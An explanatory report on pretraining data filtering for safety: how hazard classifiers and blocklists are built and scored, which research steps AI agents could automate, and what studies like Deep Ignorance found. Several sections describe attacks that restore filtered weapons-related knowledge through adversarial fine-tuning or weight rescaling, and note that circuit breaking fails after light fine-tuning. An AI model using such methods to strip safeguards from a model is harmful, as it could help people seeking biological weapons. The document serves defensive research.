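# Automating research on pretraining data filtering for safety

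## What is pretraining data filtering, and which parts of the research could be automated?

Pretraining data filtering means removing selected text from a language model's training data before training begins. Developers filter for several reasons, including quality and copyright. Filtering for safety targets text that could make the model dangerous or offensive, such as papers on enhancing viruses or pages of racist abuse. Research on these filters consists largely of writing code, running experiments and reading the results, which AI agents (language models that operate a computer over many steps) can increasingly do. How much of this work they could take over depends a good deal on how long each experiment takes.

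### Training stages and filters

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model processes a huge corpus, much of it web pages, and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures its prediction errors. It is the average, over all tokens, of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* were always 0.5, the loss would be 0.69, and if it were always 0.1, the loss would be 2.30, so better predictions give a lower loss. Researchers can also compute the loss on text about one subject. A low loss on virology papers is a sign that the model has learned some virology.

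Midtraining, which some papers call annealing, is a shorter stage after most of pretraining that uses selected text of higher quality. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. A safety filter normally has to cover both pretraining and midtraining, since the model can learn from a hazardous paper in either stage.

A filter uses a rule, or a classifier with a threshold, to decide which text to remove. The crudest rule is a blocklist, which drops any page containing a forbidden word. A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that scores how likely each document is to belong to some category. The filter removes any document that scores above the threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more of the unwanted text, but also more of the text that should be kept.

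Recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of caught documents that are unwanted. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a hazardous-biology classifier with 98% recall but only 44% precision, which removed more than 8% of the training data. If those rates held across the whole corpus, the filter would remove about 80 of every 1,000 documents, of which 35 would be hazardous and 45 harmless, and it would miss about one hazardous document. If the 45 harmless documents are mostly ordinary biology papers, losing them may make the model worse at ordinary biology.

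### What safety filters remove

Hazardous technical knowledge is information that would help someone attack computer systems or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Researchers remove it from pretraining data so that the model will be unable to help, however a user asks. They call the knowledge they want to remove the forget domain and the knowledge they want to keep the retain domain. The boundary between the two is blurred because a vaccine researcher needs to know much of what a weapon-maker would about a pathogen.

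The aim of filtering out toxic language, such as slurs, threats and harassment, is to change how the model talks. A model imitates its training text, so removing abuse from the corpus should reduce abuse in the output.

Text about AI misbehaviour includes stories of rebellious machines, research papers on how models might deceive their overseers, and commentary predicting that they will. The worry is that a model learns from such text how AI systems behave and then behaves that way itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied only the AI-related content in the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights). Discussion of misaligned AIs (systems that act against their developers' intentions) could make the resulting model less aligned. Filtering out text about AI misbehaviour might also make models less capable of it. *Enhancing Model Safety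 through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) suggests, as an idea for future work, that a model that has never seen papers on effective sabotage or deception might be less capable of either, as well as less inclined to them.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. One plausible reason is that a model is unlikely to learn a laboratory protocol unless its training data contains that protocol or something close to it, but it can learn rudeness and dishonesty from almost any part of the corpus.

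### Why developers filter instead of suppressing knowledge later

The usual safeguard is refusal training, a part of post-training, which leaves the knowledge in the model. Users can sometimes reach that knowledge with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals. Anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away, a particular problem for open-weight models because anyone can download them. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of filtering, reports in its abstract that existing post-training safeguards withstand no more than a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at undoing them. Unlearning tries to delete particular knowledge from a trained model, but Chen and colleagues note that people can often still elicit the "unlearned" material, or that the procedure damages other abilities. Filtering instead aims to keep the model from learning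 the material in the first place. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind *Deep Ignorance*, argues in a summary of the study that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with a subject it knows nothing about.

Besides the expense of scanning a huge corpus, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as drawbacks of filtering. Mistakes are also slow to fix, because a developer who finds that a filter removed too much or too little may have to pretrain the model again, whereas they can change how a model refuses requests by adjusting post-training.

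### From profanity lists to weapons filters

Early safety filters were simple rules that dropped text from particular web addresses or text with explicit profanity (Raffel and colleagues, 2020, and Xue, 2020, both cited in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, 2026). These rules removed only a little harmful content, and they also removed harmless text. Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that unwanted words often appear in otherwise benign documents, so deleting the whole document throws away good data (cited in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026).

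Google used a different approach to toxicity, called conditional training, for PaLM 2, a language model from 2023. The developer keeps the text but puts a special label in front of it, and later uses the labels to steer the model towards less toxic text. This may be adequate for toxicity, but it does not suit weapons knowledge, because the model still learns whatever is in the labelled text.

Developers have only recently disclosed filtering for hazardous knowledge. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, and stated that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). OpenAI expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology than o4-mini, a proprietary model of similar general ability for which it had not cut back biology data in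 the same way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the biology performance of gpt-oss was instead "not off trend". This is no evidence that the filter worked, and only weak evidence that it did nothing, because two separately trained models can differ in many ways. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model showed its greatest capability in biology when OpenAI tested the upper limit of its abilities.

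Most developers' statements since then have been brief:

- **Google DeepMind.** Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names pornographic and violent content and child sexual abuse material, and no weapons knowledge. The company has since published cards for newer models, among them Gemini 4 Argon, which appears in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* with an update in October 2026.
- **Anthropic.** The account of training data in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions filtering methods "including deduplication and classification", without naming a hazard.
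- **OpenAI.** The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering to reduce personal information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the company filtered text "for quality and safety" and that its measures against illegal content may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known material. Weapons knowledge does not come up in the summary.
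- **Meta.** Meta describes the protections of its Muse Spark model as starting with "filtering the data the model learns from".
- **Beam.** The developers of this model removed sexual content and sensitive personal data, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves detection of individual harms to future work.

OpenAI also attributes part of GPT-6 Astra's improved alignment to the composition of its pretraining data. This is close to the idea behind filtering out text about AI misbehaviour, though "composition" could as easily mean adding good examples as removing bad ones.

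A developer's statement that it filters pretraining data is therefore weak evidence about what its model has learned. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, reports that the model scored 88.4% on the biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It restricts that help with safeguards applied when the model is used, and relaxes them for vetted life scientists, who use the same weights. A company with such customers has some reason not to filter biology out of its pretraining data.

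In 2025 EleutherAI complained that no model provider had described its filtering method, how much data it removed or the measured effect on the model. The statements above do not provide those details. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune that AI companies keep pretraining details to themselves for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

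Researchers test a filter in two loops, one much faster than the other. In the inner loop, they build a classifier, score it on labeled documents, change something and try again. Each round takes minutes or hours. In the outer loop, they train a language model on the filtered data and test its knowledge and behavior, which takes days or weeks. They also need a model trained the same way on unfiltered data, because they measure the filter's effect by comparing the two models. Applying the filter takes little computation by comparison. EleutherAI filtered more than 400 million documents with less than 1% additional computation.

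| Research step | Loop | Can an AI agent do it unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target | Before both | In part; dual-use cases need expert judgement |
| Label examples | Inner | Yes, using a language model as labeller, with spot checks |
| Train the classifier | Inner | Yes |
| Set the threshold | Both | It can propose values at once; choosing well requires trained models |
| Train a model on the filtered data | Outer | It can launch and supervise the run, but has to wait for it |
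| Evaluate the model | Outer | Mostly, once the model exists |
| Revise the filter | Both | At once after a classifier test, otherwise only after training |

The inner loop suits agents well. Even the labels don't have to come from people. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they prompted language models to write harmful and harmless ones. The nearest public measure of the skill the inner loop requires is probably MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions in which an agent trains a model on supplied data and is scored on examples it has not seen. In Meta's tests, scores ranged from 15.8 for Muse Spark to 52.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. The higher scores may overstate the models' skill, because Meta found signs that Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were recalling winning solutions in some competitions. On the other hand, all of these models predate the autumn 2026 releases, and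 building a text classifier is a fairly standard task.

Defining what the filter should remove is harder to automate, although it involves no long training run. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a revision of the classifier that blocks dangerous biology conversations with a deployed model. The company spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate permitted from restricted content and sought comments from internal and external experts, then retrained the classifier and checked the result. That classifier screens conversations rather than training data, but a pretraining filter needs the same kind of rules. An agent cannot find an error in the definition by improving its inner-loop score, because the labels follow the definition, and a classifier that agrees with them perfectly will reproduce the error.

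Choosing the threshold involves both loops. An agent can compute precision and recall at a thousand thresholds almost instantly, but these don't measure how much hazardous knowledge a model would still acquire at each one, or how much ordinary chemistry it would lose. Measuring that directly for ten thresholds takes eleven training runs, one for each threshold and one for the unfiltered twin. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, another group that works on filtering, have wanted to study how the effects of filtering change with scale but have lacked the compute. Extra researchers, human or automated, would not by themselves relieve that shortage.

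## Does a more accurate classifier make a better filter?

If a classifier's score in the inner loop reliably predicted the outer loop's result, agents could do most of the work of designing filters without waiting for training runs. Anthropic's filtering study gives reason to doubt that it does. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers for CBRN text and then pretrained models from scratch on the filtered data. Of the three filters they tried, the one that included their highest-scoring classifier performed worst.

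### Five ways to score a document

Chen and colleagues built five kinds of classifier, each of which gives a document a harmfulness score.

Two of the five classifiers start from a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about acceptable content. For example, the constitution behind Anthropic's safeguards for live conversations permits help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most strictly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The prompted classifier is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model that receives the constitution and a document, then flags the document if it breaks the rules. The fine-tuned classifier is a far smaller model trained further on examples labelled harmful or harmless.

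Holdout loss compares an ordinary base model with a "canary model" that specialises in harmful CBRN text, either because the researchers fine-tuned it on such documents or because they put some in its prompt. If the base model has a loss of 2.5 on a document and the canary model only 2.1, the document probably resembles the harmful text. A low loss under the canary model alone would be weak evidence, because some text, such as legal boilerplate, is easy for any model to predict.

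FastText is an older, simpler method that learns a numerical vector for each word and each pair of adjacent words, then combines them to classify a document. It takes orders of magnitude less compute to run than even the small fine-tuned model. The method that takes the least compute measures how densely a document uses names from a list of CBRN names that warrant caution. It can't catch a laboratory protocol that doesn't name the pathogen, and Chen and colleagues meant it to cover only some kinds of harm.

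### F1 scores on synthetic documents

Chen and colleagues compared the classifiers on their machine-written documents. They generated the harmless ones by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. They generated the harmful ones by prompting a "helpful-only" version of the same model, which does not refuse requests, to answer questions from WMDP. The choice of question determines the label, so nobody has to read the documents to label them, and an agent could produce thousands in an afternoon.

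The researchers scored each classifier except the name list by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. The prompted classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94.

F1 also depends on how common harmful documents are in the test set. Suppose a test set is half harmful and half harmless, and a classifier has 96% precision and 96% recall on it. It therefore wrongly flags 4% of the harmless documents. At the same error rates, on 10,000 web pages of which 100 are harmful, it catches 96 of the harmful pages but also flags 396 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision drops to about 20% and F1 to 0.32, although the classifier is no worse at telling the two kinds apart.

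For this reason, F1 scores from different studies are hard to compare. The hazardous-biology classifier that EleutherAI used after a keyword blocklist has an F1 of only 0.61 because its precision is 44%. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* nonetheless describes EleutherAI's filtering as highly effective.

### What happened in the trained models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier. They tested this classifier alone and in two combinations. One ran it in parallel with the list of names, which also flagged documents. The other followed it with the prompted classifier, presumably to review only the documents that the fine-tuned classifier had flagged.

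For each comparison, they pretrained one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. When they added the prompted classifier, filtering no longer lowered the model's WMDP score, which was slightly higher than with no filtering. The rise may be noise, but the lack of a reduction is harder to dismiss because the fine-tuned classifier alone did lower the score.

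Chen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, so the F1 scores may not hold for real documents. A definition of harm may also be too subtle to state in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. They did not test either explanation. If the fine-tuned classifier was also trained on synthetic text, as Anthropic's earlier constitutional classifiers were, the first explanation is incomplete, because the fine-tuned classifier worked on the real corpus. If the second step reviewed only flagged documents, it could only restore some of them. In that case, much of the text from which the model learned to answer WMDP questions may have been in documents that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had classified as harmless.

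An agent told to maximise F1 would have chosen the prompted classifier, and the synthetic test would not have exposed the mistake. A spot check of the removed text might not have exposed it either. The researchers read samples of flagged documents and found that they matched the material they wanted to remove, which is evidence about precision but can't reveal harmful documents that the filter left in.

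They settled on the fine-tuned classifier alone. At the threshold they chose, filtering cut the model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing gives 25%, so the share of the margin above chance that filtering removed is

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

Both models scored close to chance. If each model guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions and the filtered one about 8%. The "33%" reduction in the study's summary is therefore the removal of a third of a small amount of knowledge. Filtering did not significantly lower scores on the tests of harmless abilities.

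### When accuracy is a better guide

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found more encouraging evidence in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that better classifiers make better filters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They filtered a corpus with successive versions of their classifier, whose F1 scores on web text ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and trained language models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. Every filter removed exactly 20% of the tokens, so no classifier could win simply by removing more. The better classifiers gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge.

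The most likely reason for the difference from Anthropic's result is the test set. Rathi and Radford measured those F1 scores on documents from FineWeb-Edu, the same web corpus they later filtered. They also used classifiers with similar designs, trained on the same labels. Chen and colleagues compared a prompted model with a fine-tuned one, and the two can fail in different ways.

Classifiers often do worse on text from a new source, a problem known as distribution shift. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured the drop for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. When the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, one classifier had an AUC of 0.997, meaning that it ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. On datasets left out of training, its AUC fell to 0.912, so ranking errors rose from 0.3% of pairs to 8.8%. An agent can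 run this kind of test with almost no extra work, provided that its labelled documents come from several sources.

Anthropic had a milder version of the problem with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. On a few hundred synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. In use, it flagged some conversations that turned out to be about news from the Middle East, although Anthropic judged that it performed well overall.

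Even correct labels on real documents can describe the wrong property. The evidence comes mainly from quality filters, which try to keep the most useful text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared such filters with human annotators' judgments. AskLLM, which prompts a language model about each document, agreed with the annotators best, with an AUC of about 82%. But the model trained on the text it selected scored about 28.5% on a set of benchmarks, while models trained on text from several FastText filters scored above 31%. The best and worst FastText filters agreed with the annotators about equally, at around 73%, so agreement with annotators could not have shown which filter was better.

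Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, offer a partial explanation. A quality classifier learns to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web text. If *p*<sub>good</sub>(*x*) and *p*<sub>web</sub>(*x*) are the probabilities of drawing document *x* from each, an ideal classifier gives the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*<sub>good</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>good</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>web</sub>(*x*)).

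This score is high for documents that are unlike ordinary web text, even if they are not typical of the good set. With most of the good sets tested, stricter filtering raised a model's accuracy on school science questions but eventually made it worse at predicting the good documents.

A hazard classifier probably has a similar bias and will score text full of distinctive weapons vocabulary highest, even though a model might learn more from a dry methods section. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects medical content, which does not fully overlap with the real target, any text that improves medical ability.

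Heavy optimisation can widen such a gap. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) found that as quality filtering became stricter, average accuracy across 13 tasks rose and then fell, because the remaining documents increasingly had superficial features that the classifier scored highly. An agent that revises a classifier thousands of times against one fixed score may be more prone to this problem than a researcher who tries five versions.

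### Choosing the threshold

Chen and colleagues trained models at several thresholds and plotted safety against usefulness. They scored each multiple-choice test by dividing the filtered model's margin above chance by the unfiltered model's. At their chosen threshold, the WMDP score is 0.67. For prose and code, the score is 2 minus the ratio of filtered to unfiltered perplexity, where perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A 5% rise in perplexity therefore gives a score of 0.95. A good filter gives a low score on WMDP and scores near 1 on everything else.

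Setting the threshold too low mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology. Results on mathematics were noisy, with some thresholds appearing to help and others to hurt. The headline figure of 33% depends on the chosen threshold of 0.939. The researchers probably picked that threshold after seeing the test results, so the figure may be slightly too favorable.

Missed documents seem to do disproportionate damage. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the forget domain, and the researchers hid some of the Spanish stories from the filter. Even a small share of missed stories sharply reduced the model's loss on Spanish. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels and also found that the first few errors weakened the filter most.

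A lower threshold can make up for a mediocre classifier by catching more of the forget domain. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%. Aggressive filtering generally hurt performance, but larger models learned the retain domain better from what was left. The best threshold may therefore depend on model size. If so, an agent that tunes the threshold on small models could choose one that removes too few tokens for a large model.

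A very strict filter can discard much of the text it is meant to keep. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted a corpus with nothing above American elementary-school level, so that they could study what a model learns from it. On a test set of graded reading material, their filter let through none of the more advanced passages but also removed about 65% of the suitable ones. That loss was acceptable for a research model with 5 billion parameters, but it would be too large for most developers of general-purpose models.

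Whatever threshold the developer chooses applies to every user of the model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each training run produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A developer that wants one version for vetted virologists and another for the public has to train two models.

### Which of this work could an agent do?

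One remedy for distribution shift is to label documents from the corpus itself. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B to score real pretraining documents on five levels of risk. The researchers held back some of the scored documents to test classifiers that need less compute. An agent could run this procedure once someone had written the scoring instructions. But Anthropic's prompted classifier was also a language model judging real documents, and it was the part that failed. If it failed because it was poor at identifying what counts as harmful, labels from a similar model could have the same fault.

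Labelling every document with a large model is too expensive. Li and colleagues estimated that their labelling prompts would cost $0.0066 per document, or about $46 million for all 6.95 billion documents in FineWeb-Edu. The usual solution is to label a sample with a large model and train a small one to imitate it. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labelled 104.6 million documents with a 32-billion-parameter model and used those labels to train a 0.5-billion-parameter labeller. Agreement between labellers was about the same whether the small model trained on 12 billion tokens or 82 billion, so a much smaller sample would probably have been enough. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) released more than three billion sets of labels covering 18 properties of documents, including safety. They scored their small labellers by agreement with a frontier model, so a high score is not direct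 evidence of a better filter.

Software already does some of the refinement. Li and colleagues ran OpenEvolve for 50 rounds on each of three prompts. OpenEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. They also tried a second optimiser. No labelling method was much better than the others, so they trained classifiers on the different sets of labels and kept the set that gave the best classifier. Labels from one model worked better than labels on which two different models agreed. Li and colleagues suspect that requiring agreement discarded the borderline documents that a classifier learns most from. An agent could run all of these comparisons in the inner loop.

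The choice of metric also matters. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), Gemma-3-27B-IT was among the worst labellers by F1 because it often missed the exact quality grade, but it was relatively good at ranking documents, which matters more for a filter with an adjustable threshold. Training on labels from a weak classifier is also risky. When Rathi and Radford trained a larger classifier on a weak one's whole-document labels, it did consistently worse than the weak one.

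Agents could also do much of the auditing of filters. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) ran four existing filters for toxic and sexual content on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. An agent could produce counts like these with only the filters, a sample of text and some code.

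People had to decide which removals were mistakes. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so that figure is not an error rate for the whole web. The annotators also weighed the harm of keeping each text against the harm of removing it, and they agreed only 85% of the time.

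Missed documents are harder to audit because they are rare. If one unflagged document in 1,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one. A language model could label 100,000 unflagged documents for about $660 at the price Li and colleagues paid, and should find around 100 hazardous ones if its labels are right. An expert could then check the documents the model labelled hazardous in a day or two, along with a few hundred of the rest in case the model misses the same kinds of hazardous documents as the filter.

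## What does removing hazardous knowledge achieve in a full training run?

The main public evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a study by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained language models from scratch with and without text on hazardous biology, then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Filtering removed much of the targeted knowledge and little else, and the gap in the models' knowledge persisted through far more retraining than earlier safeguards had withstood. It is less clear how well these results apply to the more capable models that companies release.

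### A blocklist followed by a classifier

WMDP comes with 24,453 scientific papers on subjects close to biological weapons and 66,360 on general biology. EleutherAI held back some of the hazardous papers for testing and gave 15,231 others to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. The model listed technical terms that rarely appear in general text, then checked that each was relevant to biological risk. The final blocklist had 6,178 terms. Some are specialised, such as "filoviruses", but others are as ordinary as "bioinformatics" and "taq dna polymerase", a standard laboratory enzyme.

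Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. This cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the midtraining documents without using a language model. The researchers could then delete everything the blocklist flagged or pass it to a second stage for review.

The second stage was ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and news-style articles, and had Llama 3.3 label about 75,000 flagged web pages. They chose a threshold that removed about 5% of the midtraining documents, and did little further tuning for fear of overfitting. Building and running both stages took at most 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

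The recall of 98% and precision of 44% that other studies cite are for the blocklist alone, not for the classifier that reviews its output. The recall figure may also overstate how much hazardous material the blocklist catches, because the blocklist had already flagged every web page in the test set. Any hazardous web pages it missed were left out of the calculation.

### The strong and weak filters compared

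EleutherAI trained each of its 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Half of the midtraining data was web text, and the rest was mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia and worked examples of following instructions. The researchers included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would learn the hazardous material, and they trained it until it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP. They trained the filtered models with the same settings and number of tokens, repeating a few documents to make up for those removed.

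The strong filter deleted every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it removed only 4.96%. The researchers filled that gap with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the model would still see about as much science. An appendix adds two models for which the classifier also reviewed the pretraining data.

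| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (the strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (the weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
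| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

The robust version of WMDP-Bio leaves out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and the cloze version scores each answer without showing the model the choices. Guessing gives 25% on both. The general average combines MMLU, two common-sense tests, and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

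On the full WMDP-Bio, the score fell from 52.8% to 39.9% with the strong filter and 41.2% with the weak one. The strong filter therefore removed about 46% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance (25%), and the weak filter about 42%. Anthropic's filter removed a third of a much smaller margin. EleutherAI says its best filters bring WMDP-Bio down to nearly random chance. This is accurate for the cloze version but overstated for the multiple-choice versions, where every filtered model stayed well above 25%.

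The researchers also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen fewer exam questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap of roughly ten points remained.

All four filters clearly worked, but the scores don't show which one worked best. The robust version has 868 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the four filtered models are less than three points apart. An agent that paid for four full training runs, one per filter, and kept the model with the lowest score would be choosing largely by luck.

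The differences in general knowledge are a little more informative. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and both models with blocklist-only midtraining scored 43.2% on it, below the other three, most likely because the blocklist removes a lot of harmless science. EleutherAI calls the weak filter its most effective setup for this reason. The weak filter's higher general average is less informative, since nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA. LAMBADA scores rose by eight to ten points when the researchers trained the models on multiple-choice questions, so they seem to depend on things other than knowledge.

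EleutherAI trained another model with an "extra-weak" filter, which raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5 and removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of midtraining documents. If this filter were enough, developers could protect a model while losing far less data. EleutherAI has released this model with the others, so an agent could test it without training anything.

### Teaching the knowledge back

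EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on the WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and 305 million tokens, to imitate an attacker who trains a downloaded model on the missing subject. The longest attack in the earlier studies EleutherAI reviewed ran for 3,000 steps. The training material was directly relevant to the test, because the WMDP questions came from papers of this kind. The filtered models improved but remained noticeably worse on WMDP-Bio than the unfiltered baseline.

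Circuit breaking is a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. Before any tampering, it suppressed multiple-choice answers better than filtering did. But it failed after a small amount of fine-tuning, even on ordinary Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models, so an attacker with no biology papers could undo circuit breaking but not filtering. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also made it more resistant to several other attacks.

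Teaching the model falsehoods was less successful. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, then mixed the fake papers into the midtraining data. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but on the other tests it was more likely to raise the filtered model's scores than to lower them. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the model familiar enough with biology to exploit weaknesses in the test.

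Ten thousand training steps are not much of an obstacle in themselves, since the attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. EleutherAI concedes that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands, but argues that good training text may be the bottleneck, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and a language model could now do much of the sorting of public papers. Collecting genuinely dangerous material might still cost more, because fewer people can recognise it.

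Two studies from late 2026 raise a different problem: the speed of relearning depends heavily on how one measures it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models. A language model's attention layers multiply two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Doubling the weights behind one set and halving those behind the other leaves every answer unchanged but alters how the model responds to further training. A rescaling of this general kind removed no knowledge from the unfiltered model but made it slower to retrain than the filtered one. When the researchers rescaled the filtered model as well, it reached 54.0% accuracy on held-out examples, against 42.7% for the rescaled unfiltered model.

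This doesn't affect the models' scores before retraining, which are still good evidence that filtering removed knowledge. But it makes slow relearning weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing. It also suggests that an attacker could retrain a filtered model faster than EleutherAI's tests indicate by rescaling it first.

*DETER* (2026) measured recovery by loss on medical papers, in models trained on little medical text. With filtering alone, the largest model needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss. Adding suppression, meaning training updates that push the model away from predicting medical text, raised this to 2.09 million tokens, which is about 20 times as much but still 0.010% of the tokens used in pretraining. As a share of pretraining tokens, EleutherAI's attack used about 100 times as much text as the filtered model in *DETER* needed,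 and it did not close the gap.

The choice of measure probably explains much of this difference. A model can lower its loss on medical papers quickly by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer WMDP questions. The question-answering result is more relevant for a developer worried about weapons. Loss is more convenient for small experiments, but an automated researcher that relied on it might conclude that filters are much easier to undo than they are.

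### Why did OpenAI see no effect?

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini seems to contradict these results. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss to about half their size. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests, then tested them, and gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", but suggested that attackers might also gain little by adding biology data, since halving it had done so little.

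The biggest difference between the two studies is probably the amount removed. Suppose that 40 documents in a corpus explain how a certain virus spreads. Halving the corpus leaves about 20 of them, which may be plenty for a large model. EleutherAI tried to remove all such documents and accepted losing many harmless ones too. Since even a few missed documents can make a filter much less effective, removing half of them may achieve much less than half the effect of removing them all.

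OpenAI's comparison may not have tested its hazard filter. According to OpenAI's online model card, *gpt oss*, the company removed hazardous biosecurity text by reusing the filters from GPT-4o. GPT-4o is older than o4-mini, so o4-mini's training data may have gone through the same filters. The researchers name only the halving as a difference between the models. If the hazard filter was used for both, the comparison can't show whether it worked.

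The gpt-oss training data also contained trillions of tokens and focused on science and coding, which may have made up for some of the missing biology. EleutherAI avoided this problem by training an otherwise identical unfiltered model for comparison.

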